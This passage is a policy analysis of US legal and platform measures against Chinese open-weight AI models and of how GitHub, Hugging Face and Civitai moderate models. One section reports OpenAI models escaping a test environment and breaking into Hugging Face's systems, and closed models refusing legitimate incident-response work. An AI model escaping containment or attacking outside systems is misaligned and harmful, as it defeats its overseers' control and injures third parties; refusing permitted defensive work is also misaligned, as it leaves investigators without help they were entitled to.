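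An approved-model list bars staff from using any model that is not on it. To get a model listed, somebody usually has to supply test results and documents and answer for faults, which favours models with a vendor. The imaginary university group's fully open model could be left off because nobody there has time for the forms, even though it is better documented than most. Official standards can turn into such lists without a new law. Just Security gives the example of SP 800-171, a guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to protecting sensitive information, which is now a contract condition for defence suppliers. If NIST wrote tests for AI models, cloud companies and large customers might adopt them first and federal buyers later. Developers anywhere would then have to pass the tests to get their business.

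A security agency's warning against a model is not binding. But if a company keeps using the model, its auditors and insurers will want to know why, and ignoring the warning will look bad in court if there is a breach.

Governments can also make companies liable for the models they host. A host that must guarantee a model's security can test it, insure itself or drop the model. Nobody can yet guarantee that a large model has no hidden flaws, so many hosts would probably drop it. The developer would then lose commercial hosts and any fees they pay under a licence like K3's. Such a rule would reverse current practice. In documentation quoted by Just Security, Microsoft warns that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves the evaluation to the customer.

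Supply-chain rules are the closest of these tools to a ban. The US Commerce Department can prohibit dealings in foreign products through its programme for information and communications technology. In June 2024 it prohibited the products of one company, the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the firm to help the intelligence services and its software had privileged access to customers' computers. In January 2025 it prohibited a category of products, certain technology for internet-connected cars, from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Just Security suggests that the department could use either approach to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending data to Chinese servers. The programme rests on an emergency-powers law that does not let the president restrict imports of "informational materials". Two federal judges relied partly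 on that exception in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether model weights count as informational materials.

The best-known tool is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties under export restrictions. American suppliers need export licences, which are hard to get, before they can sell to a listed firm (Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). The list therefore restricts what a developer can buy, such as chips, but does not forbid Americans to download the models it gives away. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet Just Security reports that two major coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated its models. A listing may still lead a cautious legal department to drop a model. Treasury sanctions, like those behind the removal of the Linux maintainers, would do more to stop a host from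 paying for a model licence.

### The American measures of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration considered four measures against Chinese open models in 2025 and shelved all of them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published on 20 July 2026. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List and circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory about threats from Chinese developers. The White House considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accept liability for breaches.

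Axios's sources say officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation killed the four measures. Diplomacy seems to have mattered too. Stan, citing Reuters, reports that an interagency committee approved the listing of DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the administration, wary of friction with Beijing, held off.

Kimi K3 revived the debate in mid-July 2026. Uren notes that two independent indexes ranked it second and third among all models, although Moonshot conceded that it trailed the best closed ones. It was also cheap. By then some officials who had resisted restrictions had left, including White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. Axios's sources expected procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models, a slower approach than a ban.

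Within days the administration had settled on a public position, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Officials defended open-weight models in general but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, called ordinary distillation vital and large-scale covert distillation unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that did the latter. Some specialists doubted that distillation could explain K3's quality, including Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, whom Uren quotes.

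On 24 July more than 200 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions. The signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. In the letter, which does not mention China, they ask instead for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for narrowly targeted action against unlawful copying.

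Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), he denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asked for export controls on powerful chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed.

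Amodei and the signatories agree about bans but disagree about compulsory tests. A test before release matters more for an open model, because nobody can withdraw the weights later. If models had to pass before release, some would never become open, and the signatories warn against "premature restrictions" of this kind. Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with K3, and many signatories host open models or sell the chips that run them. An article in Tech Policy Press rejects a ban but argues that open models should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk.

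Since July the government has produced many proposals but few binding rules. In September the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models. The advisory is about distillation, unlike the warning to users that officials had considered in 2025. The same month, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

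*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes two stricter proposals that followed. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would forbid federal agencies to use or buy models from "foreign entities of concern" or to acquire software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to prohibit models from at least ten Chinese companies. A defence act from December 2025 already requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. Both proposals were still pending in mid-October, and the administration had not put any developer on the Entity List for distillation. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, suggested that companies' own defences might reduce the need for the government to act. Anthropic reported that its new safeguards had reduced the amount of reasoning text others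 could extract from its models by 90 to 99 per cent.

In November the administration considered a much milder measure. Three people told Reuters that companies might have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Officials hoped to discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer-service agent, was a likely target. It replied that the great majority of its AI ran on American models and that it used open versions of Chinese ones through approved US providers (蕃新聞, *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型*, 2026).

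Two days later the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. The president had just returned from a friendly meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The chairmen compared Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which small carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), their twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

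At the end of November, American companies could still legally use Chinese open models. The White House's August 2026 framework is voluntary. The main new binding rule, which the Commerce Department issued on 16 November, restricts access to computing power.

### What export law can reach

US export rules do not cover software or technology that is "published", meaning that the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. This exclusion covers most open-source software, as well as openly released weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule with the first export controls on model weights, but these applied only to the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

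The Commerce Department could narrow the exclusion, which already has exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files that let a machine produce a gun. An exception for powerful models could require American developers to get a licence before publishing weights. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, however, that it is unclear whether weights are protected speech. The exception would also do little about a model that a Chinese company publishes in China, because an American who downloads that model is importing it. An article in Just Security predicted that export controls on open models would be porous and would reduce the United States' influence.

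Export law is much stronger while the developer still controls the weights. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide. Moonshot could not switch off K3 for everyone who uses it.

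Governments can also act before a model exists, by restricting the computing power needed to train it. The November rule covers advanced chips and certain foreign data-centre activities that involve remote access to computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Kratsios had alleged that Moonshot used advanced chips in Thailand. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects to need 12 or more if it loses all access to computing overseas, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Such a rule would delay the company's future models, including closed ones, but would not affect existing copies of K3.

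China could restrict its developers far more easily than the United States can. In July 2026 Uren pointed to emerging reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models, and in November the House chairmen mentioned reports that it had considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced ones. Uren doubts that the Chinese government will long tolerate the release of increasingly capable models whose safeguards anyone can remove. If it did restrict releases, users abroad would keep the versions they had but get no new ones. American companies that depend on Chinese models would then need alternatives, whatever Washington decided.

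### Whether such limits amount to a ban

Some of Axios's sources call the 2025 measures attempts at de facto bans, but that description fits some measures much better than others.

| Measure | Status | What it would stop | What it would leave lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| China FIREWALL Act | Bill introduced in October 2026 | Federal use of Chinese models, and federal purchases of software built on them | Commercial hosting and use |
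| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Proposal in October 2026 | Use by the Defense Department of listed companies' models and derivatives | Use outside defence |
| Liability for hosts | Shelved in 2025 | Hosting by US companies that cannot guarantee security | Downloads for private use |
| Supply-chain rule | Draft shelved in 2025 | Hosting or business use, depending on the wording | Use abroad by foreigners |
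| Entity List | Panel approved DeepSeek in 2025, but no listing by mid-October 2026 | Unlicensed exports to the developer | Downloading and running its models |
| Disclosure on company websites | Under discussion in November 2026 | Nothing directly | All use |

Several modest measures together could work almost like a ban for a defence contractor or a large bank. Such firms have federal customers and compliance staff, and they can usually afford an alternative, so they might avoid Chinese models even where the law allowed them. A rule against hosting would also restrict the use of K3 more than that of a small model. Few companies own enough hardware to run a model as large as K3, so most would gain little from being allowed to download it. These measures would barely affect a hobbyist running a small model on a laptop.

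Enforcement gets harder once people modify a model. The House chairmen warn that users can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They recommend an "AI bill of materials" listing a product's components, which would help if suppliers are honest. The Senate proposal covers "derivative models", including restricted models that have been fine-tuned, compressed or merged with others, and models trained on their outputs. Read literally, this would include Nvidia's compressed version of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, although an American company distributes it. A model trained partly on a Chinese model's outputs may contain none of that model's weights, and it would be hard to prove where its abilities came from.

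The formula for estimating a lever's effect can be applied to a rule against using a Chinese model, here with invented numbers. Suppose that large firms and commercial hosts account for 70 per cent of the model's American use, that officials can trace 60 per cent of this, that 90 per cent of the traced users comply, and that 80 per cent of the use they give up does not return through a foreign host or a renamed derivative. The rule would end about 30 per cent of American use (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.30). If Americans made up a quarter of the model's users worldwide, the developer would lose less than 8 per cent of its total use. That could be a success if the aim was to protect American companies' systems, but it would give the developer little reason to change how it trains or releases models. The developer would lose a larger share of its revenue than of its use if American hosts paid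 most of the licence fees.

### Cost, competition and retaliation

American companies use Chinese models mainly because they are good and cheap. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, the three models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in October 2026 were all Chinese. Limits would push some companies towards more expensive closed models. The House chairmen accept that the United States lacks an open model with competitive price and performance. They want the government to give American open-model developers access to federal computing power and to use their products in its agencies. Nvidia, Meta and the startup Reflection AI already offer open models. If the limits came before these models caught up, companies would pay more until they did.

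Supporters of limits reply that the low prices will not last. The chairmen argue that state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers bear heavy losses, and that licences like K3's show that they are beginning to charge. This argument applies better to future versions than to existing ones. A company that has downloaded the weights can normally keep running them on the terms it accepted, which a subscription does not allow. The company may still find it expensive to switch when the old version becomes outdated.

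These limits could also reduce competition. Sacks accused the leading closed developers, "already a duopoly" by revenue, of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. A source told Axios that these developers or their allies bring the administration an idea for a ban every three to five months. But OpenAI signed the July letter, and Amodei denies ever having asked for a ban. A rule that removes the cheapest rival benefits the remaining companies, whatever they intend.

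Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns of retaliation and compares a ban with America's high tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It argues that the tariffs raised prices, reduced choice and innovation at home, and helped Chinese carmakers dominate other markets faster. The analogy holds for foreign buyers, who would be just as free to choose the Chinese product. It is weaker within America, because customs officers can stop a car at a port, while most limits on models would not block downloads. An article in Just Security similarly argues that restricting American open models might move the rest of the world to Chinese ones.

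Brookings is also too dismissive when it complains that calls for restrictions cite national security with little or no evidence. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites five reports on Chinese models by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the center's tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The paper also cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Neither finding shows that anyone planted the flaws deliberately. The findings support tests and limits for particular uses more than a ban on every Chinese model, and an American model could have similar faults.

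### Hugging Face and the case from defence

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with closed models through commercial services. The models refused much of the work because it involved real malicious commands and the services' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Uren recounts that the team used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline and identify which passwords and keys the intruders had touched. The company estimated that this took hours instead of days, and none of its sensitive data had to leave its systems.

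The episode is good evidence that a capable open model can help defenders when closed ones refuse, but weaker evidence that the model must be Chinese. An American open model of similar ability would have worked as well, if one was available. Closed providers could also make exceptions for security teams they have verified. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* proposes a technical way for an investigator to prove that the logs come from its own systems, though OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops this sort of technology and so has an interest in promoting it. Lawmakers can also write exceptions, as the China FIREWALL Act does for security research, but a company under attack does not have time to get legal advice on whether it qualifies.

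Attackers can use the same models. The House chairmen cite public reports that an intruder who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They add that in September an American developer judged Zhipu's newest open model about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But criminals do not follow procurement rules, so limits on lawful users would take these models from some defenders but not from attackers. Such limits make more sense as protection against flaws in a company's own software, for instance when a bank lets a model write code that nobody checks carefully.

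## What hosting platforms remove and what the law requires of them

Limits on lawful use leave a model's files online, but the platforms that store the files can remove them. Most open AI projects depend on one of a few such platforms. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, mainly holds code. Hugging Face holds some two million models. Civitai is a much smaller site for sharing image and video generators, many of which people use to make pornography. All three are American companies, and they mostly act on their own rules and on complaints, rarely on court orders.

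### What a platform can do to a project

Platforms have many options short of deletion. They can put a warning on a project's page or require the developer to document the model's risks. They can require visitors to log in, leave contact details and accept conditions before downloading, and sometimes to wait for approval. They can switch off a model's browser demo, which deters casual users because many lack the hardware to run the model themselves. They can also hide a project from search results and popularity lists while leaving the direct link working.

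Disabling a project makes its files unreachable but keeps them in storage, so the platform can restore them after an appeal. Deletion is permanent. Suspending an account is often harsher than either, because it can take down all the developer's work on the site, including unrelated projects. A suspended maintainer may also be unable to review changes and publish security fixes for projects that other people depend on.

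### The rules of GitHub, Hugging Face and Civitai

| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main bans that affect AI projects | Unlawful content, code that directly supports attacks, tools designed for making intimate images without consent | Unlawful content, sexual content involving minors or made without consent, other people's private information | Models of real people, sexual content involving minors, some kinds of extreme sexual content |
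| Who decides | GitHub's staff, usually after a report | Hugging Face's staff, usually after a report | Automated scans and Civitai's moderators |
| How to appeal | Online form; counter-notice in copyright cases | E-mail; counter-notice in copyright cases; outside dispute body for EU users | Request to Civitai's own moderators |

GitHub has a detailed rule for code that can be used for both attack and defence. In March 2021 it removed a researcher's demonstration of an attack on Microsoft's Exchange mail servers, and other security researchers accused it of protecting Microsoft, its owner. GitHub rewrote the rule that June. It now generally allows such code, but it may restrict a copy that criminals are using in an ongoing attack, for instance by requiring a login to see it.

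Before uploading a model to Hugging Face, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to a copy of the policy captured in August 2026 by ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms. Unlike most platform rules, which concern the file itself, this one covers what other people might later do with the model. ConductAtlas lists it as a duty of Australian users, and the rule matches an Australian online-safety standard that has covered sites distributing AI models since December 2024.

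Hugging Face's policy lets it disable content or close an account, but ConductAtlas points out that the policy doesn't guarantee advance notice or set a deadline for answering complaints. A company's product could therefore stop working without warning if it downloads a model from the site every time it starts.

A strict policy also achieves little if nobody enforces it. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face hosted dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, all of which broke the site's rules. Many had explicit file names, so a text search could have found them.

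### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

Models are harder to moderate than posts because a moderator can't read a model's weights to decide whether it breaks a rule, and its possible outputs are practically unlimited. Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, who study how platforms govern users, examined the problem in a 2023 paper that covered all three sites. They treat a model as both content and a tool, because it can contain illegal or private material memorised in training and can also make new material for purposes its developer never considered.

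In June 2022 the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan, a language model he had fine-tuned on about 134 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a forum notorious for racism. He put the weights on Hugging Face and also used the model to run bots that posted more than 30,000 messages on the board, mostly without telling readers that they were talking to a machine.

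Hugging Face's staff first switched off the browser demonstration but left the weights available, partly because the model's page warned about its limitations. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he thought the experiment on 4chan was inappropriate. As criticism grew, the company restricted downloads and then disabled them. Hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning what Kilcher had done.

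The decision was difficult because the weights had defensible uses. Researchers could use them to study extremist language or test hate speech filters, and Kilcher pointed out that the model scored higher than its base model on a test of truthfulness. The training posts were already public. Most of the evidence against the model came from Kilcher's conduct, which a scan of the uploaded file could not have revealed.

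GitHub had an easier case in 2019 because the software's purpose was clear without long tests. The DeepNude application turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its creators withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but copies of the code appeared on GitHub, which disabled them for breaking its rule against sexually obscene content.

Image generators are now more modular, and many uploads to Civitai are small add-ons that teach a general model one face, style or pose. An add-on for an actress's face contains no pornography, and neither does a base model that can draw nude bodies, but a user can combine the two at home to make pornography of her. Moderators who judge each file separately might clear both, so they have to look for signs of what a file is for in its title, its sample images and the other files in the same folder.

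Gorwa and Veale also found an apparent inconsistency, which 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. Hugging Face had removed two models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, but not models of Joe Biden's. One of the removed models was named after Winnie-the-Pooh, a character often used to mock Xi. A few weeks before the report, the company had confirmed that China was blocking its site, though the timing does not show why it removed the models. Cloned voices can be used for satire or fraud, and a rule flexible enough to account for both uses also lets a platform treat models of two presidents differently.

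### Payment companies and Civitai

Platforms also depend on intermediaries. A website that sells subscriptions needs a payment processor to connect it with banks and card networks, and the processor can drop a customer whose business it considers risky without showing that anything on the site is illegal.

Civitai used to allow models of real people. It prohibited users from posting sexual images made with them and removed a model if the person depicted asked. But it could not see what people generated on their own computers. In April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it tightened its rules on extreme sexual content. In May it banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes that ban to the same pressure. Civitai's card processor stopped serving the site that month anyway.

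Within weeks, payment companies forced a change that years of critical reporting had not, because they threatened the whole site's revenue. A complaint about one model put almost none of it at risk. The ban was much broader than the harm, covering a model for putting a politician in a cartoon as well as one for making pornography of an actress. Developers who lost lawful models had no contract with the processor and nobody there to appeal to. Users also copied many of the banned models to Hugging Face before Civitai took them down.

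### Copyright notices and immunity in the United States

US law gives copyright owners a much faster remedy than it gives most other people. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host does not owe damages for users' infringing files if it removes them promptly after a valid notice and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. The notice must identify the work and the file, and the sender must swear to be acting for the copyright owner. If the uploader replies with a counter-notice, the host restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant sues. Hugging Face follows this procedure, according to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*.

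The procedure suits a pirated song better than a model. After LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against a script that downloaded them. It is unclear whether copyright protects weights at all, and when a model infringes someone else's copyright. In November 2025 a court in London held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training, because they did not store them. A week later a court in Munich held that a language model contained copies of song lyrics it had memorised. A host that receives a notice about a model can hardly settle these questions itself, so its safest response is to remove the model.

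Hosts can resist removal demands, as GitHub eventually did in 2020. The American recording industry's trade body told GitHub that youtube-dl, a program for saving online videos, unlawfully bypassed YouTube's copy protection. GitHub took the program down but restored it a little over three weeks later, after lawyers for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, explained how it worked. GitHub then promised to have legal and technical experts review every such claim and to leave projects online in doubtful cases. It also set up a million-dollar fund to defend developers, a response that a smaller host could not easily have matched.

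Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has given hosts broad protection from most other claims since 1996. It prevents courts from treating a host as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provides. A person whose face appears in a deepfake model will therefore struggle to sue the website that hosts it, though Section 230 does not protect the model's author. The law separately protects a host's good-faith decisions to remove objectionable material. The immunity does not cover federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims.

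Section 230 probably protects a site that only stores another person's weights, since the weights are information that the other person provided. Protection is less certain if the site also runs the model for visitors, because the site then helps produce new images or text, and a court might decide that it partly created them.

The Take It Down Act of 2025 gave victims more protection. Since May 2026, it has required platforms that carry user content to remove intimate images and videos published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The requirement doesn't cover the models that can generate them, so a platform can comply by deleting the images and videos while continuing to host the model.

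### Europe's notice procedure

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, sets one procedure for every kind of illegal content. Anyone can notify a host. The host counts as knowing about the content if the notice is precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. It then loses its protection from liability unless it acts promptly. The host must also give the uploader reasons for any restriction. EU countries may not require hosts to monitor everything they store.

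Larger platforms must also let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they may not rely on software alone to decide the complaint. Users can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt from these duties, so a small model host may have to explain its decision to a developer but not offer an appeal.

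Whether a notice gives a host the required knowledge depends roughly on how obvious the model's purpose is. A notice that links to a model named after an actress, with pornographic samples on its page, usually will. A notice warning that a general model could help somebody write malware probably will not, because the host would have to test the model to find out. Even if the test confirmed the warning, the weights would not be illegal on that basis, because most dual-use software is lawful.

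### Sanctions law and code hosts

Sanctions law leaves a host much less discretion. In July 2019 GitHub restricted developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US trade sanctions, and many of them lost access to private projects without warning. The restrictions depended on where developers lived, even if their code was harmless. In January 2021 GitHub obtained a US government licence to offer its full service in Iran again.

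The Tornado Cash case came closer to a ban on code. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned this service, which hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, after North Korean hackers had used it. GitHub removed the project's code and suspended contributors' accounts the same day. Five weeks later the Treasury said that Americans could still copy, publish and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it in read-only form. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning software that nobody owns or controls, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025.

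GitHub removed more than the law required, because it had hours to decide and faced severe penalties for doing too little. If the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese AI developer, Hugging Face would be in much the same position. It would have to close the developer's own account, but it might wait weeks for guidance on whether it also had to remove copies of the weights uploaded by others.

### California's AI Transparency Act

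California's AI Transparency Act is unusual in explicitly regulating model hosts. It aims to make AI-generated images, video and audio identifiable by requiring developers to embed a latent disclosure, a machine-readable mark that records the provider, the system and the time of creation. Legislators have amended the act twice.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Act passed for providers with more than one million monthly users |
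| October 2025 | Amendment delays the act to August 2026 and adds duties for model hosts |
| 2 August 2026 | Providers' duties begin |
| 30 September 2026 | Second amendment, SB 1000, removes the user threshold and takes effect at once |
| 1 January 2027 | Hosts' duty begins |

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), a hosting platform may not "knowingly make available" a generative system that does not place the required disclosures. The definition of a hosting platform covers any website or application, regardless of size, that offers a system's source code or weights for download.

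The hosting rule originally covered only systems from the few companies with over a million users. SB 1000 extended it. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, defines a provider as anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California. The Build's *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a software engineer's blog post written before the bill passed, explains that a hobbyist who uploads a modified image generator becomes a provider, and that Hugging Face must not knowingly host the model unless it adds the required marks. The act does not cover language models that produce only text, so it does not affect a hobbyist who strips such a model of its refusals.

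The duty is hard to meet with open weights. In many image generators, separate code adds the mark after the model has produced the picture, and anyone who downloads the system can delete that code. Developers can also train a mark into the weights, but further training may remove it. The act requires a mark that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only as far as this is technically feasible. The Build argues that the text doesn't make clear whether the feasibility clause excuses open image models almost entirely or leaves them illegal to publish in California. A court would probably avoid the harsher reading, but a host's lawyers may not want to wait for a ruling.

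The word "knowingly" seems to exempt a host that has never examined a model, which gives hosts a reason not to look. The Build expects platforms to use blanket filters, block Californian visitors or require a declaration of compliance with each upload. The 2025 amendment set the penalty at $5,000 per violation. If a court counted each model as a separate violation, a host that knowingly offered 10,000 unmarked image generators would owe $50 million.

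Open-source companies objected mainly to another clause, on revoking licences. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) required a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer had disabled the marks. An early version of SB 1000 kept compulsory revocation and shortened the deadline to 72 hours. In June 2026 GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. They argued that open licences are generally irrevocable and that people build on open code because nobody can withdraw permission later. They preferred the approach of the EU's code of practice on transparency, under which it is enough to tell downstream users about good practice in the documentation.

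The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), a staff analysis from the same month, recorded no formal opposition, but it quoted TechNet, a technology trade group that otherwise supported the bill, complaining that developers would have to police their customers. By then the draft specified that providers did not have to monitor licensees and had to act only against identifiable ones. The free-software advocate Bradley Kuhn, whom The Build cites, thought the dispute was moot because the models in question were not free software.

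The coalition got most of what it wanted. Under the final text, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains, a provider who learns of such a change has 72 hours to revoke the licensee's licence or send the licensee a notice. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and must report back. If the licensee does neither, the provider informs California's attorney general. A developer can therefore comply without revoking an open licence, but the licensee must still stop using a system that breaks the act, including any copies, whatever rights the licence grants.

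### Whether a US government could order weights removed

No federal statute gives an agency general power to order a lawful model off a website. If Congress passed such a statute, developers would challenge it under the First Amendment, and both sides would cite the encryption cases of the 1990s.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government treated such software as a munition and required an export licence to post it online, where foreigners could download it. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions and did not provide for prompt review by a court. The judges limited their ruling to source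 code, which programmers read and write to exchange ideas, and left open the status of object code, which normally only machines read.

*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government then relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the full court never decided the case.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had brought a similar challenge because he wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate what code does when somebody runs it if the rule serves a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The judges sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules without deciding whether the old ones were lawful.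 In 2001 a third appeals court applied much the same test to a program that unlocked DVDs. It agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order that barred a hacker magazine from posting it or linking to it.

Weights resemble object code more than source code, because no person writes the individual numbers and hardly anyone can learn much by reading them. There is still a case for treating weights as speech, since researchers publish, compare and study them to share what they know, and a model reflects many choices by its developers about what it should say. The case against is that a model is like a machine, whose design may be protected speech although the machine is not.

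Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not courts eventually decide that weights are speech. Under the *Bernstein* panel's reasoning, these protections would be clear standards, short deadlines and quick review by a judge. They would slow the government down, but courts might strike down a licensing law without them after companies had spent years complying with it.

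The Supreme Court's TikTok decision helps the government somewhat. In January 2025 the court upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing the app while its Chinese parent company controlled it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and found that the data TikTok collects from Americans justified the law. That reasoning applies poorly to open weights, because a model running on the user's own computer need not send anything to its developer. The government would have to rely on other dangers, such as hidden flaws or help with cyberattacks, and show that they were serious enough.

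In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. A court might likewise block the release of a model that could help people make biological weapons, but it would have to act before the weights spread.

### The case for stronger duties

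Supporters of stronger duties can cite what platforms leave online. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake models in 2025, with about 15 million downloads in total. Almost all of the models depicted women, and most were on Civitai, which had ample opportunity to notice them.

Many of these models are also easy to find. A host can remove a model whose title names an actress and a sexual act without having a general method for judging models. A law could require hosts to respond to notices about such models within a few days, as the Take It Down Act does for images, without requiring them to inspect anything in advance.

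Public rules could also replace some private pressure. Legislators debate rules openly and courts can strike them down, but neither check applied when Civitai's payment processor changed what thousands of developers could publish. A clear legal duty with a right of appeal might let a platform tell its payment company that it already meets a recognised standard.

### The case against

A host earns almost nothing from a free project but could owe a large penalty for keeping it, so it has good reason to remove anything doubtful, as GitHub did with Tornado Cash. A developer without a lawyer will often give up instead of appealing. Vaguer legal duties make this problem worse, because a cautious host will treat every unclear case as a violation.

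In *Code as Content*, Cheng (2025) argues that lawmakers wrote their moderation rules with social media in mind and overlooked how software differs. Unlike posts, programs depend on one another. An estimated 96 per cent of commercial and other codebases in a 2024 industry review contained open-source components. In 2016 a programmer withdrew eleven lines of code from a public library and broke thousands of projects that relied on them. Removing a widely used model or training library by mistake could do similar damage. Cheng also questions whether platforms are best placed to prevent harm, and notes that recent cybersecurity policy focuses on other parties.

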